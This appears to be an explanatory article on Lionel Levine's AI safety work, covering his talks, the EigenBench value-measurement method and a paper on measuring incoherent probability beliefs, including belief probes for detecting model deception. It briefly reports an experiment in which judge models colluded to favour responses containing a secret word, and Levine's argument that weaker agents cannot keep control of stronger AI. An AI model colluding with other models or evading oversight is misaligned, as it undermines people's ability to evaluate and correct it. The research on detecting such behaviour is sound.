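# Lionel Levine on AI safety: forum record, talks, teaching and research

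## What Levine has said in public about AI safety

Lionel Levine is a mathematician at Cornell University who works on probability and combinatorics. Most of his papers are about simple rules for moving chips or particles around a grid, and the large-scale patterns the rules produce over a long time. Since at least 2023, he has also been interested in AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of his work there relates to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value.

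No post or comment traceable to Levine is known on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two closely linked websites where a good deal of informal alignment research appears. LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum covers only alignment research. Contributors often use pseudonyms, so he may have posted under one. LessWrong users have summarised two papers he co-wrote, but the record of his own opinions consists mainly of a statement he signed, the abstracts of two talks and the slides of a third.

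### A signature, two talks and a course

Levine signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center announced it on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which gave most prominence to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. The list of signatories doesn't give dates, so Levine may have signed later. Signing commits him to the view that extinction from AI is a serious enough possibility to plan for, but not to any particular probability of catastrophe or any particular remedy.

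On 5 December 2023, Levine gave a talk titled *Math (education) for AI safety* to an online seminar on undergraduate mathematics teaching (Levine, 2023). His abstract begins with the observation that many of today's mathematics students will be tomorrow's AI engineers. He grants that technical progress may be inevitable but argues that its direction is not, because the technologies a civilisation pursues depend on the choices of individual people. This matters to his argument because there would be little point in asking future engineers to wrestle with the ethics of AI if nobody's choices could change how it developed. He wanted the audience's ideas on how to get students to think hard about those ethical questions, and he told people to expect mostly questions and come ready to debate.

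In *Math for AI Safety*, a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge on 31 October 2024, Levine (2024) asked what mathematicians could contribute to a good outcome from AI. His running example was Activated Random Walk, a model he has studied for years, in which particles move on a grid. An active particle hops to random neighbouring points and occasionally falls asleep if it is alone. It then stays where it is until an active particle lands on it and wakes it. On an infinite grid with few particles, activity at each point eventually stops, but above a critical density it never dies out. The rules fit in a paragraph and take a few lines to program, but the theorems are hard to prove. This makes Activated Random Walk a convenient way to show an audience what language models could and could not do in reasoning and coding. The shortcomings he showed were those of 2024 models and don't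 indicate what later models can do.

Both abstracts include the remark that AI holds great promise and, "many believe, great peril". The remark reports what other people believe and doesn't give Levine's own estimate. But he signed the extinction statement, so it would be odd to read the wording as a sign of doubt.

Levine has also taught a course at Cornell called *Mathematics for AI Safety*. A 2026 graduate course of the same name at the Fields Institute in Toronto refers students to his lecture notes, and to notes by Roger Grosse of Toronto and Boaz Barak of Harvard. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a grant of $342,645 to Cornell for Levine's research on AI alignment and safety, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

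### Research between the talks

Some of Levine's AI papers are only loosely connected to safety. The CSAuthors bibliography page *Lionel Levine* lists him as a co-author of FrontierMath (2024), a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems for AI. Hess and Levine's *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024), which is closer to his own field, measures how inconsistent a set of probability judgements is.

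The 2024 paper that drew a write-up on LessWrong is *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* by Wu, Morris and Levine. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and at each token it computes internal states that it can use later. Wu, Morris and Levine studied why these stored states turn out to be useful. One possibility is "pre-caching", where the model does extra work at the current token solely to help with later ones. The other is "breadcrumbs", where the work needed for the current prediction also happens to help with later ones.

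To separate the two, Wu, Morris and Levine changed the training. Training adjusts a model's parameters using a gradient, which measures how changing each parameter would change the model's errors. Part of that gradient reflects how computation at one position affects errors at later positions. They set that part to zero and called the result myopic training, because it no longer trains the model to prepare for later positions.

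*Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary on LessWrong, reports that pre-caching can happen but mattered much less in natural language than on an artificial task. In the artificial task, the right output at each step was the current number plus the sines of the previous ten. The sine of the current number is needed only at later steps, and the ordinarily trained model computed it in advance while the myopic one did not. In natural language, a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, reached an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, against 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. Preventing the model from preparing for later tokens therefore removed about 6% of what it gained from having context.

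It would be a mistake to apply that figure to modern systems, because the gap grew with size when the team repeated the comparison on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The only person who replied to the summary asked for more critique and some connection to AI safety. One plausible connection is that a model preparing for later tokens does computation that its current output doesn't reveal, but this is an inference, and Levine is not on record as saying it.

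### The case against obedient AI

Levine's fullest statement of his views is in *Measuring AI Values* (2026), the slides for a talk at the Global AI Seminar on 24 February 2026. They are on his website under his name, and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, designed them. The file still has blank links and a reminder to fill them in before presenting, so the version he showed may have differed. Some of the slides' bluntness may come from the format.

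The usual definition of alignment covers both what people intend and what they value, but Levine treats the two separately. Value alignment is widely endorsed but hard to define. He asks whether values are inner beliefs or whatever a system's behaviour reveals, whether an aligned AI shares human values or obeys instructions, and whose values count. Measuring values also runs into Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, people optimise the measure and neglect whatever it leaves out. Levine argues that these difficulties led AI companies to settle for intent alignment, meaning AI that does what its developers want. His example is Anthropic's Claude, which is trained on a written constitution that stresses helpfulness to users. He thinks Claude works as intended and serves the company's interests rather than humanity's.

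His complaint about intent alignment is that it is hard, insufficient and unnecessary.

Levine's argument that control is hard borrows from Hinton, who said in 2023 that we know of no examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones. Humans control cows and bulldozers because humans are smarter, but Levine says intelligence alone can't keep control over an agent that is stronger in every respect. He states this as fact early in the slides. Near the end, he lists among the open questions a conjecture that weak agents cannot maintain control over uniformly stronger ones, and adds that a counterexample would amount to an existence proof for safe superhuman AI. The claim is better treated as a conjecture, because he neither defines "uniformly stronger" nor offers a proof. He expects control to be hard but has not shown that it is.

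Levine's most persuasive charge, and his simplest, is that obedience is "insufficient" to secure a good future. Even if AI reliably did what its makers wanted, it would matter who those makers were, and Levine names Sam Altman, Xi Jinping and Elon Musk. Perfect obedience concentrates power in whoever gives the orders. Someone could answer that institutions might divide that control, but this concedes his point that obedience alone is not enough.

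Levine uses the example of babies to explain why control is "unnecessary". A baby can't control its own limbs, let alone an adult, but it thrives because parents evolved to care about their children and other adults care about it too. So a weak party can do well without control if the strong party values its welfare. Levine, again following Hinton, suggests aiming for AI that cares about people in a similar way.

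The analogy shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not how to produce one. Over a very long time, evolution favoured parents whose children survived, and AI developers have no such process. Levine's own list of open questions includes the problem that training a system on a reward does not ensure that the system ends up wanting that reward. If developers can't reliably instil an intention to obey, it is hard to see why they could reliably instil love, so giving up on control seems to replace one unsolved problem with another.

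He may well agree, because his first recommendation is not to build superhuman AI. That would take international treaties modeled on nuclear nonproliferation, monitoring of computing power, and enforced regulation. Coordination is hard, he writes, "But not as hard as alignment!" He gives no argument for that comparison, though much depends on it. His second recommendation applies whether or not coordination succeeds. Even if it does, people will still deploy increasingly capable systems and will need to know what those systems value, a need that becomes far more urgent if coordination fails.

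### Letting models judge each other

Levine proposes a tool for this called EigenBench, which Chang, Piff and colleagues (2026), with Levine as the last of five authors, presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *EigenBench* addresses the lack of an answer key for kindness. An examiner can mark a model's chemistry against the right answers, but different judges understand kindness differently.

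The user supplies a constitution, meaning a list of criteria that describe a value system. Models then respond to everyday scenarios without seeing the constitution. Another model acts as judge, comparing two responses against the criteria without being told which model wrote which, and picks one or declares a tie. If its preference flips when the responses swap places, the comparison counts as a tie. The researchers use many such comparisons to estimate how much each judge $i$ trusts each model $j$, and collect the estimates in a matrix $T$ whose rows each add up to 1.

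A plain average would give every judge the same say. EigenBench gives more weight to judges that themselves score well:

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij}$$

Here $t_j$ is the final score of model $j$. The scores appear on both sides of the equation, so the method starts with equal weights, computes scores, uses them as the new weights, and repeats until the scores settle. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in much the same way. In a made-up case with two models, the first gives 0.6 of its trust to itself and 0.4 to the second, while the second gives 0.3 to the first and 0.7 to itself. A plain average gives scores of 0.45 and 0.55. The weighted scores settle at about 0.43 and 0.57, because the second model is trusted more and so its judgments get more weight.

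All of this assumes that a model which embodies a value better is also a better judge of it. The LessWrong post *Notes on EigenBench*, by a self-described newcomer to the field, finds this generally plausible but offers excessive compliance as a possible exception. An excessively compliant judge might give high ratings because they please people, while a sophisticated judge without the trait could easily spot it. The post labels this as speculation, but it is right that having a trait is different from being able to recognise it.

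Levine's main evidence on the other side is a test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that have right answers. Fifteen models judged each other's choices on 448 questions without the answer key, and the resulting ranking matched the true one with a Kendall correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. He concludes that the method "Works for facts and values." The test supports the claim about facts. A model that knows the chemistry is nearly bound to be a good judge of chemistry answers, so the assumption ought to hold for GPQA, but it might not hold for kindness.

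Fine-tuning a small Llama model on a constitution about being loving raised its score from 1426 to 1573, on a scale like that used for chess ratings. Putting the constitution in its prompt instead raised the score to 1579. The method can evidently detect a deliberate attempt to instil a value. Human judges differed from the models no more than the models differed from each other.

The result on character supports Levine's reading of it less well. The team tested five models with five personas each. The persona accounted for 79% of the differences in score and the underlying model for 21%. Levine takes the 21% as a sign that character persists across prompts. The figure gives that view some support, but the prompt mattered almost four times as much, and whoever deploys a model can usually rewrite the prompt. A score of this kind therefore describes a model together with its instructions.

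The choice of judges may also affect the scores. In one experiment, five colluding models favoured any response containing a secret word, and the scores of the three honest models stayed stable. That result is reassuring about collusion but less informative about a bias that all the judges share without colluding. *Notes on EigenBench* proposes a sensible check, running the method with one aligned model among many misaligned ones. It also points out that the scores describe typical behaviour, so a model could rank highly and still fail badly in rare situations. Both concerns are most serious when the system under test is far more capable than most of its judges, which is the scenario Levine most wants a backup for.

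Levine concedes the deeper limitation that EigenBench measures behaviour, whereas values are internal. One of the four student projects he is mentoring in spring 2026 at Math+AI @ Cornell, a research lab for students and faculty, addresses this gap between behaviour and values. An agent trained to collect coins in a game may, in a new environment, keep doing things that used to accompany coins even when they no longer yield any. The project aims to define what motivates such an agent without looking inside it, by finding the smallest change to the environment, and the smallest change to the agent's training, that would alter its behaviour.

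## Measuring how far a set of beliefs conflicts

EigenBench computes a score from judgments that nobody can check against a correct answer. Levine had already worked on a similar problem with Rowan Hess in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (December 2024), where the judgments are probabilities that contradict each other. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain has made a mistake, because the two should add up to 100%. The paper is about how to measure the size of such a mistake and how to find the single probability distribution that best fits the stated numbers.

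Estimates for a set of events are coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. A world is one way things could turn out, described in enough detail to settle whether each event happens. A distribution gives each world a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens. The estimates are coherent if some choice of weights, however implausible, reproduces all of them.

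### Finding the nearest coherent estimates

Hess and Levine choose the distribution that minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the distribution's probabilities are from the stated ones. Their main example is binary KL divergence, which applies a standard measure of the difference between two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) to one yes-or-no event at a time. If someone states probability $q_i$ for event $i$, and a candidate distribution gives it probability $p_i$, the total loss is

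$$L(p) = \sum_i \left[\, p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + (1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i} \,\right]$$

Each term is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The measure of incoherence is the smallest total that any distribution can reach, and the probabilities that give this total are the best fit.

In the rain example, a 50% chance of no rain implies a 50% chance of rain, so the person has in effect given rain a probability of both 0.7 and 0.5. The best fit is about 0.604, and the loss is about 0.043 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

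The loss of 0.043 is a penalty that the person could have avoided without knowing anything more about the weather. A common way to score a forecast is to take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. If it rains, the original pair of estimates scores 1.050 and the fitted pair scores 1.007. If it stays dry, the scores are 1.897 and 1.854. The fitted pair scores about 0.043 lower either way. In general, moving to the best fit lowers the score by at least the amount of the loss in every world, as long as none of the stated probabilities is exactly 0 or 1.

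The order of $p$ and $q$ in the formula matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. If the two are swapped, the best fit for rain is the ordinary average, 0.6, and the loss is about 0.042. The difference is tiny here but can be large when a source claims certainty. If one source gives an event probability 0 and another gives it 0.5, the best fit in the swapped version is 0.25. In Hess and Levine's version, the loss is infinite unless the candidate also gives the event probability 0, so a source that claims certainty overrides the others. If two sources are certain of opposite things, every candidate has infinite loss. This is awkward if the sources are often overconfident.

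KL divergence is only one possible loss. No later paper is known to use or criticise Hess and Levine's paper, but Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, derive a closely related measure from betting, without citing them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. If the rain probabilities are treated as prices, someone who sells half a unit of each bet collects 0.60 and pays out 0.50, since exactly one bet wins, for a profit of 0.10. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest such profit per unit staked. They show that it equals the distance to the nearest coherent estimates, where distance is the largest change to any single estimate.

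The two measures differ on which mistakes are serious. Someone who gives rain a 1% chance and no rain a 79% chance also faces a guaranteed loss of 0.10, but the KL loss is about 0.145, more than three times its earlier value. KL divergence treats a conflict between 1% and 21% as much worse than one between 50% and 70%, which seems right for rare disasters. The betting measure is easier to interpret and stays finite when someone claims certainty.

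### The shape of the coherent estimates

With more events, it helps to picture the estimates as a point in space. Suppose someone gives probabilities for A, for B, and for "A and B". The three numbers are coordinates, and there are four worlds: both events happen, only A does, only B does, or neither does. These worlds are the points (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Coherent estimates are weighted averages of the four points, so together they fill the tetrahedron that has those points as corners. A flat-sided solid like this is a polytope, and its flat sides are its facets. Each facet corresponds to a limit on the estimates:

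- P(A and B) is at least 0.
- P(A and B) is at most P(A).
- P(A and B) is at most P(B).
- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) is at most 1.

The left-hand side of the last limit is the probability that at least one of the events happens. Estimates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 break this limit, though not obviously, because 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 is 1.1. Under Hess and Levine's loss, the best fit is about 0.56, 0.67 and 0.23, and the loss is about 0.008, a fifth of the loss in the rain example.

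This fit lies on the facet of the tetrahedron where the fourth world has no weight, so the fitted distribution is certain that A or B will happen, though the person never claimed that. Whenever estimates break one of these limits, the nearest coherent point is on the boundary, and the fit assigns the person a certainty they didn't express. It may still be the best single distribution for their numbers, but it would be rash to read it as what they really think.

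Hess and Levine characterise the facets for any given set of events. The problem is finite because every coherent set of estimates is a weighted average of worlds, so a linear inequality holds for all coherent estimates exactly when it holds in each world. To define a facet, the inequality must also hold with equality in enough worlds to determine a flat side. In three dimensions this takes three worlds that don't lie on one line, and in $n$ dimensions $n$ worlds in general position.

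Checking beliefs two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose three jurors each vote yes or no, and someone estimates that each pair of jurors has a 0.3 probability of agreeing. With three voters and two options, at least one pair must agree, so the three probabilities must add up to at least 1. These estimates add up to only 0.9, so they are incoherent, even though any two of them are consistent with each other.

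Checking all of them at once takes a lot of computation. Thirty events with no logical links between them allow over a billion worlds. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) cites the result that testing full coherence is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Dragonevskiy therefore looks for Dutch books only within small groups of statements linked by a rule of logic. Checking larger groups catches more contradictions but takes more computation. Using Hess and Levine's measure in practice would require a similar restriction, and the results would then depend on which groups the user chose.

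### Merging forecasts

One of the paper's two applications is merging several experts' forecasts into one coherent forecast. Experts can each be coherent on their own and still conflict with each other. For example, one might give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.7, while another gives "A and B" a probability of 0.2. A simple average can't resolve the conflict, because the experts answered different questions. Minimising a loss over distributions can, because a distribution assigns a probability to every event the experts mentioned.

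Hess and Levine normalise each expert's loss before combining the losses. Without some such step, experts could gain influence just by repeating themselves. Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning an election, while another gives a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. If every estimate counts equally, the best fit for the chance of winning is about 55%. If each forecaster's loss is instead an average over their own estimates, it is about 62%. Counting every estimate equally would also let someone who answered forty questions far outweigh someone who answered two.

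Equal influence is a fair default when nothing is known about the forecasters, but a poor one when some have much better records than others or when several got their numbers from the same source. Coherence doesn't help with either problem, because the fit depends only on the forecasts, not on the forecasters' records or sources.

### Reading beliefs out of a language model

The other application is belief elicitation, which here means finding out what probabilities a language model assigns to statements. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small separate model that takes the language model's internal activations on a statement and outputs a probability that the statement is true. Training a probe usually requires statements whose truth is known. In 2022, Burns and colleagues avoided this requirement by training a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that added up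 to 1, and to favour confident answers.

Burns and colleagues needed the second term because a probe could satisfy the first by answering 0.5 to everything. Hess and Levine generalise the method from a statement and its negation to richer sets of statements, which make it harder for a probe to stay consistent while giving uninformative answers. For example, the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to the probability of "A", so answering 0.5 to all three is incoherent, and no separate term is needed to rule it out.

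The paper reports no experiment on a language model. An appendix has a small test on guessing masked letters, but its results, about 34% and 33%, are too close to show much. Hess and Levine don't give a safety reason for this work. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give one for measuring beliefs in general. If researchers could tell what a model takes to be true, they would have a way to detect deception and to check whether the reasons a model gives for a decision are its actual reasons.

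A later paper, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), used probes on 12 open models, with statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. In each setting, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements passed every coherence test exactly. But the typical adjustment needed to reach the nearest coherent probabilities was only 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words. A yes-or-no test would have failed nearly every pair, which is a good reason to measure incoherence by degree, as Hess and Levine do.

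Andrews and Sarkar asked models directly instead of using probes. They gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with each of the 14 questions in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked was about 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and about 0.2 for the least, Mistral Small 3.2. When the researchers put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, its incoherence almost vanished. Incoherence rose sharply when they added a note from the user such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

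This sensitivity is a problem for any attempt to elicit a model's beliefs. The formula needs a stated probability $q_i$ for each event, and it isn't clear which number to use if the model's answer changes with the wording. Andrews and Sarkar call coherence a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. A large loss could mean that the model has conflicting beliefs, or that it has none in particular and is reacting to the prompt.

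### Coherent and wrong

A set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still be false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster can't be Dutch-booked, because all their probabilities come from a single distribution, which assigns probability 1 to one absurd world. A probe that assigned its probabilities this way would have zero loss.

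In the rain example, repairing the estimates reduces the penalty from 1.897 to 1.854 if the day turns out dry. The improvement is guaranteed, but almost all of the error remains, because the person thought rain was likely and it didn't rain.

Herrmann and Levinstein turned this into an objection to finding beliefs by coherence. Their paper appeared in May 2024, seven months before Hess and Levine's, so it isn't a reply, but the objection applies to any method of this type. They argue that coherence is "too weak" to pick out beliefs, because too many other things satisfy it. Suppose a probe has learned to detect whether most Westerners believe a statement. Its outputs might be about as coherent as those of a probe that detects what the model itself takes to be true. Adding more statements, with more complicated logical links, would rule out some of these alternatives, but Herrmann and Levinstein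 expect that many would remain.

They seem to be right about this, and the polytope shows why. Each corner is a complete, consistent description of the world, and only one corner describes the actual world. The facets separate coherent estimates from incoherent ones, but they don't identify the true corner, even if more logical constraints are added.

Experiments have found the same problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting accurate answers from a model without labels, including Burns and colleagues' probe. In one test, a model had to classify public statements as true or false, but the statements also differed in political leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning instead, because it was the more prominent feature inside the model. No method was reliable across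 all the tests.

Unsupervised methods can still work well when truth is the prominent feature. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training data by searching for labels that were logically consistent and that the model could predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones on a test of common misconceptions and a test of school mathematics. The method did no better than chance when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, a preference the model could not have guessed. These results are more encouraging for elicitation without labels than for coherence on its own. The method used only simple logical rules, such as that two different answers can't both be true, mainly to block trivial solutions, and otherwise relied largely on what the model had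 already learned.

The more coherent of Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. A natural explanation is that better models do better at both. If so, coherence is a useful sign of quality as long as nobody trains for it directly.

Dragonevskiy did train for it, and ran into Goodhart's law, the problem Levine raises about measuring values. Training a small model against an adversary that searched for Dutch books cut the profit available from a statement and its negation about a hundredfold, but half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. A larger model with 7 billion parameters had close to zero measured incoherence on many questions, partly because it was almost completely certain of its answers, much like the forecaster with the 150% stocks. Adding a term for calibration, which means events given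 a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time, prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy. The training did not reduce factual hallucination.

Checking calibration and checking coherence reveal different errors. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes a forecaster who always knows whether A will happen and answers 0 or 1 accordingly, but always answers 0.5 when asked about not-A. If A happens half the time, the answers to each question are perfectly calibrated, yet the two answers contradict each other every time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, found a similar problem in real models, which gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common fixes that improved calibration left these violations unchanged.

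Kato also derives lower bounds on a forecaster's total miscalibration from contradictions in its answers, even when nobody knows the right ones. If a forecaster's average probabilities for A and not-A add up to 1.2, at least one set of answers must be miscalibrated, whatever the truth about A. Seven tests on real systems gave bounds between 0.029 and 0.194. A bound of zero does not show that a forecaster is well calibrated, since a coherent forecaster can be as wrong as any other.

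So a high loss on Hess and Levine's measure is good evidence of a problem, but a low loss is only weak evidence that anything is right. Herrmann and Levinstein would add three requirements: a representation should be accurate on questions with known answers, work the same way across different subjects, and be used by the model. Researchers can test the last requirement by altering the representation and checking whether the model's answers change to match. This test would help with the probe that tracks popular opinion, because editing a feature the model doesn't rely on should have little effect on its behavior.
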